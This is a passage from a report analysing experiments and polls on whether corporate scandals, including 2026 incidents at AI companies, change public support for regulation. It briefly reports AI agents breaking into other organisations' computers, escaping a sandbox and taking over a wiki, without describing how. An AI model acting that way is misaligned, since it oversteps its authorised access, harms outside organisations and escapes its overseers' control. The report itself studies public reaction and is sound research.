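The 99 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's other numbers. Each additional point of anger was associated with a 0.194 increase in salience, so the effect through anger comes to about 0.31. The total effect on salience was 0.44, which would leave about 30 percent unexplained by anger. The gap may come from differences between the statistical models, but it is a reason to treat the 99 percent figure with caution.

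A deeper problem is that the researchers randomly assigned the article but could not randomly assign anger. The calculation therefore combines the article's causal effect on anger with a mere correlation between anger and support for regulation. Someone who had already lost money to a data thief might become angrier at the article and also want more regulation, even if the anger didn't cause the support. Or the article might convince readers that the law had failed, and that belief might produce both the anger and the support, without one causing the other.

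The calculation works only if there is no hidden influence of this kind, an assumption statisticians call sequential ignorability. Researchers can't check this assumption directly. They can only estimate how strong a hidden influence would have to be to eliminate the result.

An experiment in Australia gives reason for doubt. For *Media Frames, Partisan Identification and the Australian Banking Scandal*, Culpepper and Lee surveyed 1,200 Australians in late December 2018, just after a year of public hearings on bank misconduct. Each participant read one of three articles about Commonwealth Bank charging fees to dead customers. One article focused on the victims, another on a regulator that punished too weakly, and the third on how governments of both main parties had let the banks get their way.

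All three articles made readers angrier, the first and third by about one point on a five-point scale, but none significantly changed support for financial regulation in the sample as a whole. Support changed only among people with no party allegiance who had read the article blaming both parties. A quarter of the sample had no allegiance and 233 people read that article, so the finding probably rests on about 60 readers. Culpepper and Lee warn against generalising from it, and they calculate that an unmeasured factor with a fairly modest influence would erase the apparent role of anger.

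Anger alone, then, doesn't reliably lead people to support a rule. One plausible explanation is that angry people also need to believe a rule would help, and Australians had just spent a year hearing about a regulator that did not use its powers. Another is that the article came too late to change many minds. About 74 percent of respondents agreed that regulators should take banks to court, and after a year of headlines few readers can have learned much from one more story.

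The Australian result is relevant to AI companies because the public has already heard about a series of incidents at OpenAI and its rivals. Further disclosures could make people furious without changing what they want the law to do.

### FTX and the question of blame

The Facebook experiment's research team also planned to study a future corporate scandal. They had already run a baseline survey of Americans' political views, and research assistants monitored Twitter and Google searches for a big enough scandal. In November 2022 FTX, once worth more than $32 billion, filed for bankruptcy. Within two weeks the team recontacted its respondents, and 2,036 answered.

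About two-thirds of respondents picked out the FTX collapse from a list of events as one that had been in the news. On average, they supported cryptocurrency regulation slightly more than those who did not, scoring 3.76 against 3.68 on a five-point scale. But the difference ran in opposite directions by party. Democrats who knew of the scandal were 0.19 points more supportive of regulation than Democrats who did not, while Republicans who knew of it were 0.21 points less supportive than other Republicans.

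This part of the study was observational, and people who follow the news differ from people who don't. Those who knew about FTX had higher incomes and knew more about politics. The researchers adjusted for such differences and got similar results when they compared closely matched groups. Neither method can account for unmeasured differences. For example, a Republican who reads a lot of financial news may have disliked cryptocurrency regulation long before FTX failed.

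The team therefore also ran an experiment in March and April 2023 with 968 other Americans. Some read an article about the collapse, which the researchers had compiled from left- and right-leaning outlets and showed without a newspaper's name. The rest read about Office Depot. The scandal article raised support for cryptocurrency regulation by 0.11 points, similar to the effect of the bank stories. This time, though, the whole effect came from Republicans, whose support rose by 0.23 points, while Democrats' support did not change.

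The researchers had not predicted this, and a difference between subgroups in a sample of under 1,000 could easily fail to replicate. If the difference is real, it suggests that Republican resistance to regulation came partly from what Republicans had heard about the scandal. The article used in the experiment explained that unclear regulation had created the conditions for the fraud. In the two months after the collapse, Fox News and the Wall Street Journal had covered morality much more than regulation, while the New York Times and MSNBC had done the reverse.

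In March 2023 the team asked its original respondents what had caused the collapse, allowing them to choose more than one cause. The lower two rows of the table group people on the political right who had heard of the scandal by where they first learned of it.

| Who answered | Blamed executives' moral failings | Blamed a lack of regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 18% | 31% |
| Republicans | 41% | 14% |
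| People on the right, from right-leaning news | 59% | 12% |
| People on the right, from left-leaning news | 35% | 26% |

Conservatives who learned about FTX from left-leaning news were about twice as likely to blame missing regulation as those who learned about it from conservative outlets. The coverage may have caused the difference, but conservatives who read the New York Times were probably less typical conservatives already. The experiment makes it more believable that coverage had an effect, because the researchers chose what each participant read, and Republicans who read about the regulatory gap became more supportive of regulation.

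A dishonest founder and missing checks can both contribute to the same disaster, so it isn't obvious why blaming the founder should make a rule less attractive. Auditors inspect company accounts because some executives are dishonest and nobody can tell in advance which ones. The man who took over FTX after its bankruptcy, and who had earlier dealt with the aftermath of Enron's collapse, said he had never seen such a complete failure of corporate controls.

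But news stories that focus on one wrongdoer can make new rules seem unnecessary. Fraud was already illegal when FTX collapsed, and a court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, to 25 years in prison under existing laws. Someone who thinks he was the whole problem can reasonably conclude that the system worked and that a new rule would mostly burden honest companies. To want one, readers have to think about future fraud, which a newspaper profile of Bankman-Fried does little to encourage.

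Some scandals at AI companies are easier to blame on one person than others. The fight over Altman's dismissal and Musk's lawsuit were largely arguments about whether particular men were honest, so someone who followed them could conclude that OpenAI needed a different boss. The incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers are harder to blame on one person, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had them within a few months. If people assign blame as they seem to have done with FTX, the agent incidents should increase support for outside regulation more than those two disputes did, though no experiment has compared them.

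Politics may also have made FTX unusual. Bankman-Fried was the second-largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in the 2022 elections, which gave Republicans a reason to focus on his character. In the Cambridge Analytica experiment, the scandal did not centre on such a figure, and people on the left and right reacted alike. Several AI executives are politically prominent, so a scandal centred on one of them could divide people as FTX did.

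### How much room is left?

Democrats' views in the FTX experiment may also have stayed the same because their support for regulating cryptocurrency was already high. It averaged 4.18 out of 5 before they read anything, against 3.78 for Republicans. A similar ceiling effect could limit the influence of AI scandals, because most US adults already want the government to regulate AI safety. In 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center described concern about AI as bipartisan, so there may not be a large sceptical party left to persuade.

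The Facebook experiment supports the same conclusion. Reading about the scandal raised support for regulation by 0.125 points among people who were already very angry at big technology companies, and by 0.316 points among people who were less angry. Culpepper and colleagues use this comparison to reject the idea that scandals only affect people who are already angry. It also implies that a scandal has less effect on a public that is already alarmed. The first few disclosures about an industry might then account for most of the change in opinion, because later ones would reach people who had already made up their minds.

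These results don't fit well with the bank researchers' explanation for Switzerland. They thought the scandal didn't change Swiss readers' views because those readers had too little existing hostility towards banks for it to trigger. In the Facebook experiment, people with less hostility changed their views more. Both findings could be true if scandals most affect people in the middle, because committed admirers dismiss the story and committed critics are already as critical as they will get. That is a guess, and the Swiss result may not need its own explanation, since it wasn't clearly different from those of other countries.

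High initial support also leaves more room for an increase than it appears to. France was the only country in the Facebook experiment where average support was above 4 before anyone read the article, yet reading it still raised support there. The French effect was smaller than the American one, but the two were not statistically distinguishable. People who already agree with regulation can come to agree strongly, and polls miss this change when they report only the share who support something, as their headline figures usually do.

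Scandals can also make people care more about regulation. The effect on salience was 0.55 points in both France and the United States, even though the French had started out wanting more regulation than Americans and caring about it less. Where nearly everyone already supports a rule, but only mildly, the main effect a scandal can still have may be to make the rule more important to them.

### Between the survey and the real world

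Participants in these experiments answered the questions right after reading, and the effect of one newspaper article may well fade within days. The bank researchers set up their panel partly to study how long effects last, but *Banklash* reports only the immediate ones. The FTX team found the same partisan split in its March 2023 follow-up, about four months after the bankruptcy, as in its first survey. But that finding comes from comparing people who knew of the scandal with people who didn't, so it can't show that the scandal had a lasting effect.

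An experimenter can also make sure that everyone sees the story, whereas in real life many people miss it. The researchers chose FTX because it was so prominent, and it was on front pages for weeks, yet about a third of respondents didn't recognise it. If an article moves each reader by 0.3 points and a third of the public reads it, average opinion moves by only 0.1 points. Readers outside the experiment will also come across the company's denials and promises to do better, and commentators who think the scandal is overblown.

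The Facebook article mentioned that the company, now called Meta, had escaped legal liability over the data breach. That news is itself an argument for regulation, so it could have raised support even among readers who found the original offence unremarkable. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge this, but they kept the detail because journalists writing about a five-year-old scandal need something recent to report. They suggest that future experiments include it for some readers and leave it out for others.

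A larger limitation for anyone interested in governance scandals is that the control group read about office supplies or groceries. The comparison therefore shows the effect of a scandal relative to dull business news, but not whether a scandal has more effect than other alarming stories about technology. An experiment on AI companies would need at least one more group, which would read about an AI system causing harm by accident at a company that had followed its own rules and reported the problem promptly. If that group supported regulation as strongly as the group that read about a scandal, the failure of the company's own oversight would not explain the increase in support.

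The tested scandals also had many ordinary victims, such as bank customers and Facebook users, and readers could imagine being one of them. OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and the closure of its safety team the next year had no comparable victims, so the experiments are a poor guide to how people reacted to those events. The experiments are a better guide to reactions to the Hugging Face break-in or the Medicare case, although those mostly affected organisations.

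People whose opinions change may not act on them. The Facebook experiment asked people how likely they were, in the coming year, to join a protest about technology companies, sign a petition, contact a politician or look for more information. Reading about the scandal raised these intentions in Germany and the United States, but the rise was negligible in France and the United Kingdom. Contacting a politician takes far more effort than saying one will, and these results don't show how many people followed through.

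Culpepper and colleagues were especially struck that the readers for whom the issue became more important had been among the least politically active on technology beforehand and distrusted government more than other readers. They take this as a hint that scandals can engage voters who normally pay little attention. Part of the pattern may simply reflect that people who start with the lowest scores have the most room to rise.

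Culpepper and Lee co-wrote all of these studies. They registered their predictions in advance for most of them, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results, and they published several studies that contradicted their expectations. But they also have a book arguing that corporate scandals could save democracy, so the case would be stronger if researchers with no stake in that argument had found the same thing.

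### The nearest tests on AI

One independent team has run randomised experiments on AI and regulation, although the wrongdoers were political parties. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) randomly assigned 1,985 Americans to four groups. One group read about parties using AI to deceive voters, another about using it to reach voters, and a third about using it for routine campaign work. The control group read nothing. Reading about the deception increased support for strict AI regulation and even for banning AI development altogether.

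In a separate experiment with 4,451 people, the same researchers found no significant drop in the popularity of the political party responsible for the fake video, among either its supporters or its opponents. People wanted rules for the technology but showed no significant turn against the party that misused it. Many Republicans reacted to FTX in nearly the opposite way, blaming Sam Bankman-Fried but not calling for new rules. Party loyalty may explain part of the result, since few people abandon their party over a fake video. AI companies have no such loyal following, so a scandal could hurt their popularity more.

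Jungherr and colleagues show that a story about AI can raise demand for regulation of AI in general, including rules that have little to do with the offence in the story. They don't show that a failure inside an AI company would do the same, because the parties in their experiments used AI that others had built, and readers had no reason to think about how its makers govern themselves.

The closest thing to a test on an actual AI company is *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the consultancy Engagious. The firm held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with liberals and conservatives of both sexes. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while listening to a message to show how favorably they are reacting. The first script warned of future catastrophes and cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who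 runs Anthropic. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Between the rounds, more details of the Hugging Face break-in became public. The consultants replaced the three executives with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping their sandbox. Most participants had never heard the story, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that catastrophic risks no longer seemed far-fetched to people.

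The account is believable, but the method provides only weak evidence for it. There was no control group, and different people may have reacted differently for many reasons. The consultants also changed other parts of the script. They replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which people received much better, and they now admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. They were looking for the most effective case for safety rules, so they had no particular reason to find out which change had worked. The AI Policy Institute's May 2024 poll on the turmoil in OpenAI's safety team also lacked a control group, because it described the events to all respondents before asking whether they strengthened the case for regulation.

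In the first round of focus groups, before anyone heard about the Hugging Face break-in, participants already supported all six policies that the consultants proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included compulsory incident reports and government testing of AI systems for risks. This fits the ceiling effect rather well. The break-in seems to have changed how plausible people found the danger more than which rules they were willing to accept.

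Conservatives also remained wary of "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy, but they accepted specific measures. Some liberals doubted that any rule would work because they expected companies to flout it or officials to mishandle it, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators.

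## What have polls shown around scandals at AI companies?

Pollsters have studied opinion around AI scandals with tracking polls and with event polls, which describe a recent event and ask people what it implies. In event polls after two of OpenAI's scandals, clear majorities thought the case for regulation had grown. Tracking polls mostly show smaller changes, some of which began before the scandals that might seem to explain them.

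### Asking people what a scandal implies

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, surveyed 1,238 registered voters on 29 and 30 November 2023, about a week after Altman got his job back. *New Poll* reports that 59 percent thought "the leadership chaos at OpenAI increases the need for government regulation of AI", and 13 percent thought it reduced the need. The institute campaigns for regulation and describes its mission as partly to "pressure lawmakers to take action", so it had an interest in the result, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. If the question respondents saw also used the word "chaos", the wording encouraged a negative view of the events.

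The AI Policy Institute ran a similar poll of 1,089 registered voters on 18 May 2024, within days of the superalignment team's closure. The institute showed respondents demonstrations of GPT-4o, a new OpenAI model, and told them that many safety researchers had left and that Leike had complained about a lack of resources. Again, 59 percent said the developments increased the case for regulating AI companies, the institute reported.

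Neither question measures whether anyone changed their mind. Suppose 59 out of 100 voters have wanted the government to regulate AI for years. If a pollster asks whether turmoil at OpenAI increases the need for regulation, all 59 can honestly say yes, because the event fits what they already believed. The result would be 59 percent even though nobody changed their opinion. People who first heard of the turmoil from the pollster can also say yes.

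The May poll contains a hint that this happened. While 59 percent said the case for regulation had grown, only 47 percent said the news made them view OpenAI less favourably, and 44 percent said it made no difference. At least 12 percent therefore thought the case had grown but thought no worse of the company. That makes sense if they wanted regulation anyway, but would otherwise be an odd reaction to a scandal. Getting the same 59 percent after two such different events is also suggestive, although the May poll had a margin of error of 5.2 points, so this may be a coincidence.

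The institute could have learned more from the same number of interviews by asking a random half of respondents about regulation before describing the events.

### What voters wanted before the scandals

Most voters were wary of AI companies before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. In the summer of 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 82 percent didn't trust AI companies to regulate themselves. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the institute in early September. The institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 66 percent thought AI companies should have to include regulatory representatives on their boards.

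The 59 percent in November could therefore all be people who already distrusted self-regulation in the summer. The same sponsor paid for all of these polls, but pollsters without the sponsor's agenda also found high support before the agent incidents of July 2026. Fox News (2026) surveyed 1,002 registered voters in May, and 77 percent called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 65 percent of respondents, with majorities among Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

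Opinion can still change from levels like those, but it takes repeated questions to find out.

### How big does a change have to be?

A poll of 1,000 people will usually miss the true figure by a little, even if the pollster makes no mistakes. When true support is 60 percent, the typical error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.55 percentage points.

The difference between two such polls has a larger typical error, about 2.2 points (1.55 × √2), because both polls can be off. Pollsters conventionally allow for 1.96 times the typical error, or about 4.3 points. If nobody had changed their mind, two polls would differ by more than that only about one time in twenty, so a rise from 60 to 63 percent could easily be chance, while a rise from 60 to 66 percent probably isn't.

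In practice, the difference often has to be even larger, because pollsters give extra weight to groups they have too few of, such as young men, which makes the results less precise. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults in March 2026 and reported a margin of error of 3.3 points, about what a perfectly random sample of 880 people would give. By the same calculation, the AI Policy Institute's May 2024 poll was as precise as a random sample of about 355.

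No change in a tracking poll is weak evidence that a scandal had no effect, because an ordinary poll could miss shifts as small as those in the Facebook and bank experiments.

### The same question, before and after

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* makes the longest comparison. In December 2025, 63 percent of registered voters said they were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Worry increased most among voters under 30 and liberals, by 13 points each. The superalignment team's closure and the row over exit agreements, which happened within one week in May 2024, fell between the two polls. But companies also released new AI products and use of AI grew over those two years, so the polls can't show how much that week's events contributed to the increase.

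Quinnipiac University asked several identical questions in April 2025 and March 2026. Its *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent. The share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 percent, which is probably just outside sampling error. Both increases came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge a month before the March poll, but a revised safety policy probably changed few people's views of how AI would affect their daily lives.

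Quinnipiac polled again in late September 2026, after a summer of incidents. 최 reported in *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, for the Korean news service Newspim, that 53 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That is 2 points lower than in March, well within sampling error. The question is a poor test of how people react to a governance scandal, though, because someone can be appalled by the Hugging Face break-in without expecting it to affect their own daily life.

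Reuters and Ipsos asked a broader question, about AI's impact on society, over a shorter period. In September 2026, 39 percent said the impact was negative, up from 36 percent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. This was the highest share since the series began in March, but the 3-point change is within sampling error.

The most direct evidence on regulation comes from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October 2026, 66 percent of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up 6 points from December 2025. If both polls interviewed about 1,000 people, the rise is larger than sampling error would usually produce.

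| Question | Pollster | Earlier | Later | Change in points | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very worried about AI | Fox News | 56%, two years before | 63%, December 2025 | +7 | 1,001 in the later poll |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 | 1,397 in the later poll |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University | 69%, April 2025 | 74%, March 2026 | +5 | 1,397 in the later poll |
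| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac, via 최 | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 | 1,397, then 1,202 |
| AI has a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos, via The Straits Times | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 | 1,277 in the later poll |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60%, December 2025 | 66%, October 2026 | +6 | Not in its summary |
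| AI among the top five priorities for the president and Congress | Navigator Research | 11%, August 2026 | 21%, October 2026 | +10 | Not in its summary |

Quinnipiac found that support for regulation rose 5 points over the eleven months to March 2026, before the agent incidents. Navigator found a 6-point rise over the ten months to October, which included them. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a gradual rise that was already under way, and Navigator's increase therefore looks less like a response to the summer's events. Showing that the scandals sped up the rise would have required a Navigator poll in June or early July.

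### Is AI becoming a voting issue?

The sharpest change in the tracking polls is in how many Americans consider AI a priority. In December 2025, only 7 percent put it among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to focus on. That share rose to 11 percent in August 2026, 16 percent in September and 21 percent in October. Most of the rise came after August, so something seems to have changed in late summer. Navigator Research found that no other issue it tested gained as much during the year.

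The timing leaves it unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in caused the rise. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, so the August poll should have picked up some of the reaction, but by then AI had gained only 4 points since December. The faster rise came later, as OpenAI disclosed the wiki and Medicare incidents, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, and the midterm campaign reached its last weeks. People may also have taken the break-in seriously only after the later news. Monthly polls can't separate these explanations. Navigator also asked what the president and Congress should prioritize, while Culpepper and colleagues measured how important the issue was to people personally.

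Even after the share choosing AI tripled, AI was level with crime and taxes and far behind inflation, which 61 percent chose. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about, though half of them thought AI was moving too fast. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a candidate the AI industry had campaigned against, so it had little reason to make AI look unimportant.

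AI appears to matter much more to voters when polls don't make them choose between issues. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71 percent of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter AI safeguards. After the November midterms, ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli report on the campaign, cited exit polls in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a decisive or central factor in their choice.

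The 56 percent figure doesn't show that AI scandals decided how most people voted, because it would also include voters angry about a noisy data centre or worried about losing a job. It also has the same weakness as an event poll, since people who had already chosen a candidate can easily name AI as a reason afterwards. The rankings better show how AI compares with other concerns, and in October about four in five Americans still left it out of their top five.

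### How fast is too fast?

By autumn 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly, depending on the poll. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects four polls from September and October and one from January, with the wording of each.

| Poll in 2026, as listed by Hendrix | Respondents | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
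|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% | 60% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow down or stop | 55% | 68% | 41% | 58% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should slow down or stop until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published | Not published |
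| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% | Leaners counted with parties |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% | 74% |

The highest and lowest figures come from polls taken about a week apart. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason to say yes and an end date. CBS News asked what companies should do about the speed of research and development. Of its respondents, 37 percent chose to keep the current pace, compared with 14 percent of Quinnipiac's. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised its result by saying that people wanted to slow development but not stop it, since only 12 percent wanted a stop.

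The rise from Fox's 59 percent in January to The Economist's 71 percent in October doesn't establish that the summer's scandals changed public opinion, because the two polls asked different questions. The 12-point gap is too large for sampling error to explain, but Fox asked about the "use" of AI in the United States and offered "about the right pace" in the question. The Economist asked whether AI was "advancing too quickly or too slowly", so people had to choose the middle answer without hearing it in the question. The polls may also have reached different kinds of voters, since Fox's pollsters contact people from a voter file by phone and text, while YouGov, which polls for The Economist, interviews members of an online panel.

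In YouGov's mid-September poll, 55 percent of respondents said that companies should hold AI back. In its early October poll, 71 percent said that AI was advancing too quickly. Public opinion probably did not move 16 points in just over two weeks, so much of the gap likely comes from differences between the polls. The October question was easier to agree with, and that poll included only registered voters.

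Comparing other pairs of polls could suggest the opposite trend, or no trend. In the summer of 2023, 72 percent wanted to slow AI down. CBS's figure three years later was 55 percent, which could suggest that Americans had become more relaxed. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reported a poll in which 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower. Quinnipiac's figure in September 2026 was also 77 percent, which could suggest that opinion had not changed.

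An AI Policy Institute survey in June 2026 measured the effect of wording more directly, by asking the same 1,007 likely voters several versions of a question. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that support for federal oversight ranged from 59 percent, for national-security testing, to 78 percent, when people had to choose between compulsory standards and no regulation. Some of that gap reflects real differences between the policies. But the survey also offered an identically worded ban on local data centres twice. Support for the ban was 57 percent when the alternative was data centres without any AI rules, and 38 percent when the alternative was data centres with safeguards. That 19-point difference, among the same people over two days, is bigger than any before-and-after change in the tracking polls.

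### What else was changing opinion?

Fear for jobs grew before the 2026 agent incidents. Quinnipiac University found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent, and the share of workers worried about their own jobs rose from 21 to 30 percent. Someone can want more regulation for this reason without having a view on how OpenAI governs itself. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted it to prioritize protecting workers. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a truck driver named job losses as his main concern.

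Data centres became more unpopular over the same months as the scandals. In March 2026, 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community, and 72 percent did by September, 최 reports. The increase is larger than sampling error would explain, but the same poll found no increase in the share expecting harm to their daily lives. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three possible reasons in March, 72 percent chose electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The election campaign also drew attention to data centres. ynet counts 659 Democratic advertisements that mentioned them in the 2026 cycle, after none between 2020 and 2024.

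New models can alarm people even when a company's oversight has not failed. After watching the GPT-4o demonstrations in May 2024, 57 percent of voters said they were worried and 24 percent said they were excited. OpenAI released that model in the same week that its safety team broke up, so it would have been hard to separate the two events' effects on public opinion, even with a good tracking poll. In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. Limiting access was arguably a sign that internal governance was working, but the public still learned that such a model existed.

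The industry's own warnings may have affected public opinion as much as its failures. In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown and more oversight, and 55 percent thought slowing down would be a good thing. People who hear an AI executive ask for restraint may support it because they trust his expertise, rather than because a scandal has made them distrust AI companies.

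Voters also take cues from their parties. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, and Democrats used his position against Republicans in the midterms. In the autumn polls on the pace of AI development, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 22 to 27 points, compared with 10 points in Fox's January poll. The parties may have moved apart, but the change in wording could also explain much of the wider gap. The gap is smaller on regulation. Navigator Research found that 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation, so some Republicans who don't want companies to slow down still want rules for them.

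Accidents and governance failures are the hardest to separate, because the 2026 incidents involved both. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll in which 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. Some of them may blame OpenAI for missing the warning signs at Hugging Face, while others may just find the technology frightening. Both groups would answer this question the same way, and also a question about whether AI is moving too fast.

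Poll questions about the companies themselves are more directly relevant. In September 2026, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times, and 74 percent said in a Quinnipiac poll that month that they did not trust the companies' leaders. In 2023, 82 percent did not trust companies to regulate themselves. Because that question was different from both of the 2026 questions, the figures can't show whether trust has fallen, but they suggest that distrust was about as widespread before the first scandal as after the latest ones.

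### Who should do the regulating?

Support for more regulation does not always mean confidence in the government. When Navigator Research asked people to choose the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48 percent chose independent experts from outside government and the industry. A new federal agency came second, with 33 percent. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21 percent, and 17 percent trusted nobody on the list. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39 percent of people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither political party to handle AI well.

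Many people also expect the industry to do some of the oversight itself. In December 2025, Fox asked voters who should oversee AI, and the technology industry came first with 28 percent, narrowly ahead of state governments and Congress. In May 2026, 54 percent said the industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, and 51 percent said the same of the federal government. Respondents could choose both, and they may have meant that companies should be responsible for following rules that somebody else writes.

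Polls that asked more specific questions found strong support for outside checks. The September release of Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 65 percent of voters preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22 percent preferred voluntary review. That survey took place before the Hugging Face break-in, so the preference for binding rules did not depend on the summer's scandals.

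### Outside the United States

The best international evidence was collected before the 2026 incidents. Social Europe (2026) reports on a survey of 24,493 people in eleven countries, conducted in 2024 and 2025. A majority in every country supported an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the United Kingdom. The researchers describe the results as a baseline, not a reaction to the later debate.

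The survey also shows how much views on regulation depend on jobs. Respondents considered three scenarios in which AI replaced workers. Support for strict rules was highest when companies made no extra profit from the job losses, lower when profits rose, and lowest when new jobs appeared as well. The pattern held across the political spectrum. If unemployment rose during a run of AI scandals, support for regulation could therefore grow for reasons that had little to do with the scandals.

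Repeating the survey would be a useful test, particularly in Germany, where OpenAI's agents took over the developers' wiki. Australia would be a better place to look for a reaction because of the Medicare incident, but it was not among the eleven countries surveyed, so the survey has no earlier Australian figure for comparison.

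## Have AI researchers and company insiders changed their views?

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers the same question about regulation, or about trust in AI companies, both before and after a scandal, so there is not even a rough measure of change like the public's tracking polls. The evidence about people who have worked at the companies is what they have chosen to say in testimony, open letters and resignation posts. A few say they changed their minds, but more seem to have already held their views when a scandal gave them a reason to speak or a bigger audience.

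### Surveys of researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports predictions about the pace and effects of AI progress from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, surveyed in autumn 2023. The median respondent gave about a 5 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A researcher could lose all confidence in OpenAI's board without changing that estimate, so repeating the question would reveal little about the effect of a governance scandal.

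AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, the year OpenAI's safety team broke up. In July 2025, Katja Grace wrote that the survey's results should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

For a larger survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) contacted 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, about a month after the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements became news. Two-thirds of the respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for their real-world effects. A majority thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting priorities for AI research.

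But few of them named company power as their main concern. Asked to say in their own words what worried them most about AI, 3.9 percent mentioned the concentration of power in a few hands, 3.2 percent the profit motive and 2.1 percent the big technology companies. Misuse and misinformation each came up more than twice as often as any of these. Researchers may therefore resemble the public, in that many agree companies have too much influence but few worry about it most.

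Without a similar survey from before May 2024, nobody can tell whether these figures had changed. They are also weak evidence about staff at OpenAI and its rivals, because 77 percent of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis were only 4.3 percent of those invited, and people who care about such questions were probably more likely to answer.

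O'Donovan and colleagues describe a Pew Research Center survey, published in April 2025, in which 1,013 AI experts and the general public both wanted more regulation. The survey measured experts' views after OpenAI's first scandals but not before them.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) comes closer to the right design because its organisers survey computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. The surveys focus on AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. A monthly question about whether experts trust AI companies to check their own work could have shown a change after the Hugging Face break-in.

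### How experts read the 2023 board crisis

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who works on technology policy at Stanford, said in GZERO Media's *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat* that the crisis showed the need for "democratic governance, not corporate governance". The crisis gave her a good argument for regulation, but she already wanted it. Asked what she would do if she were still in parliament, she said she would work on regulation before, during and after the drama, and added, "I would not have changed my activities because of it."

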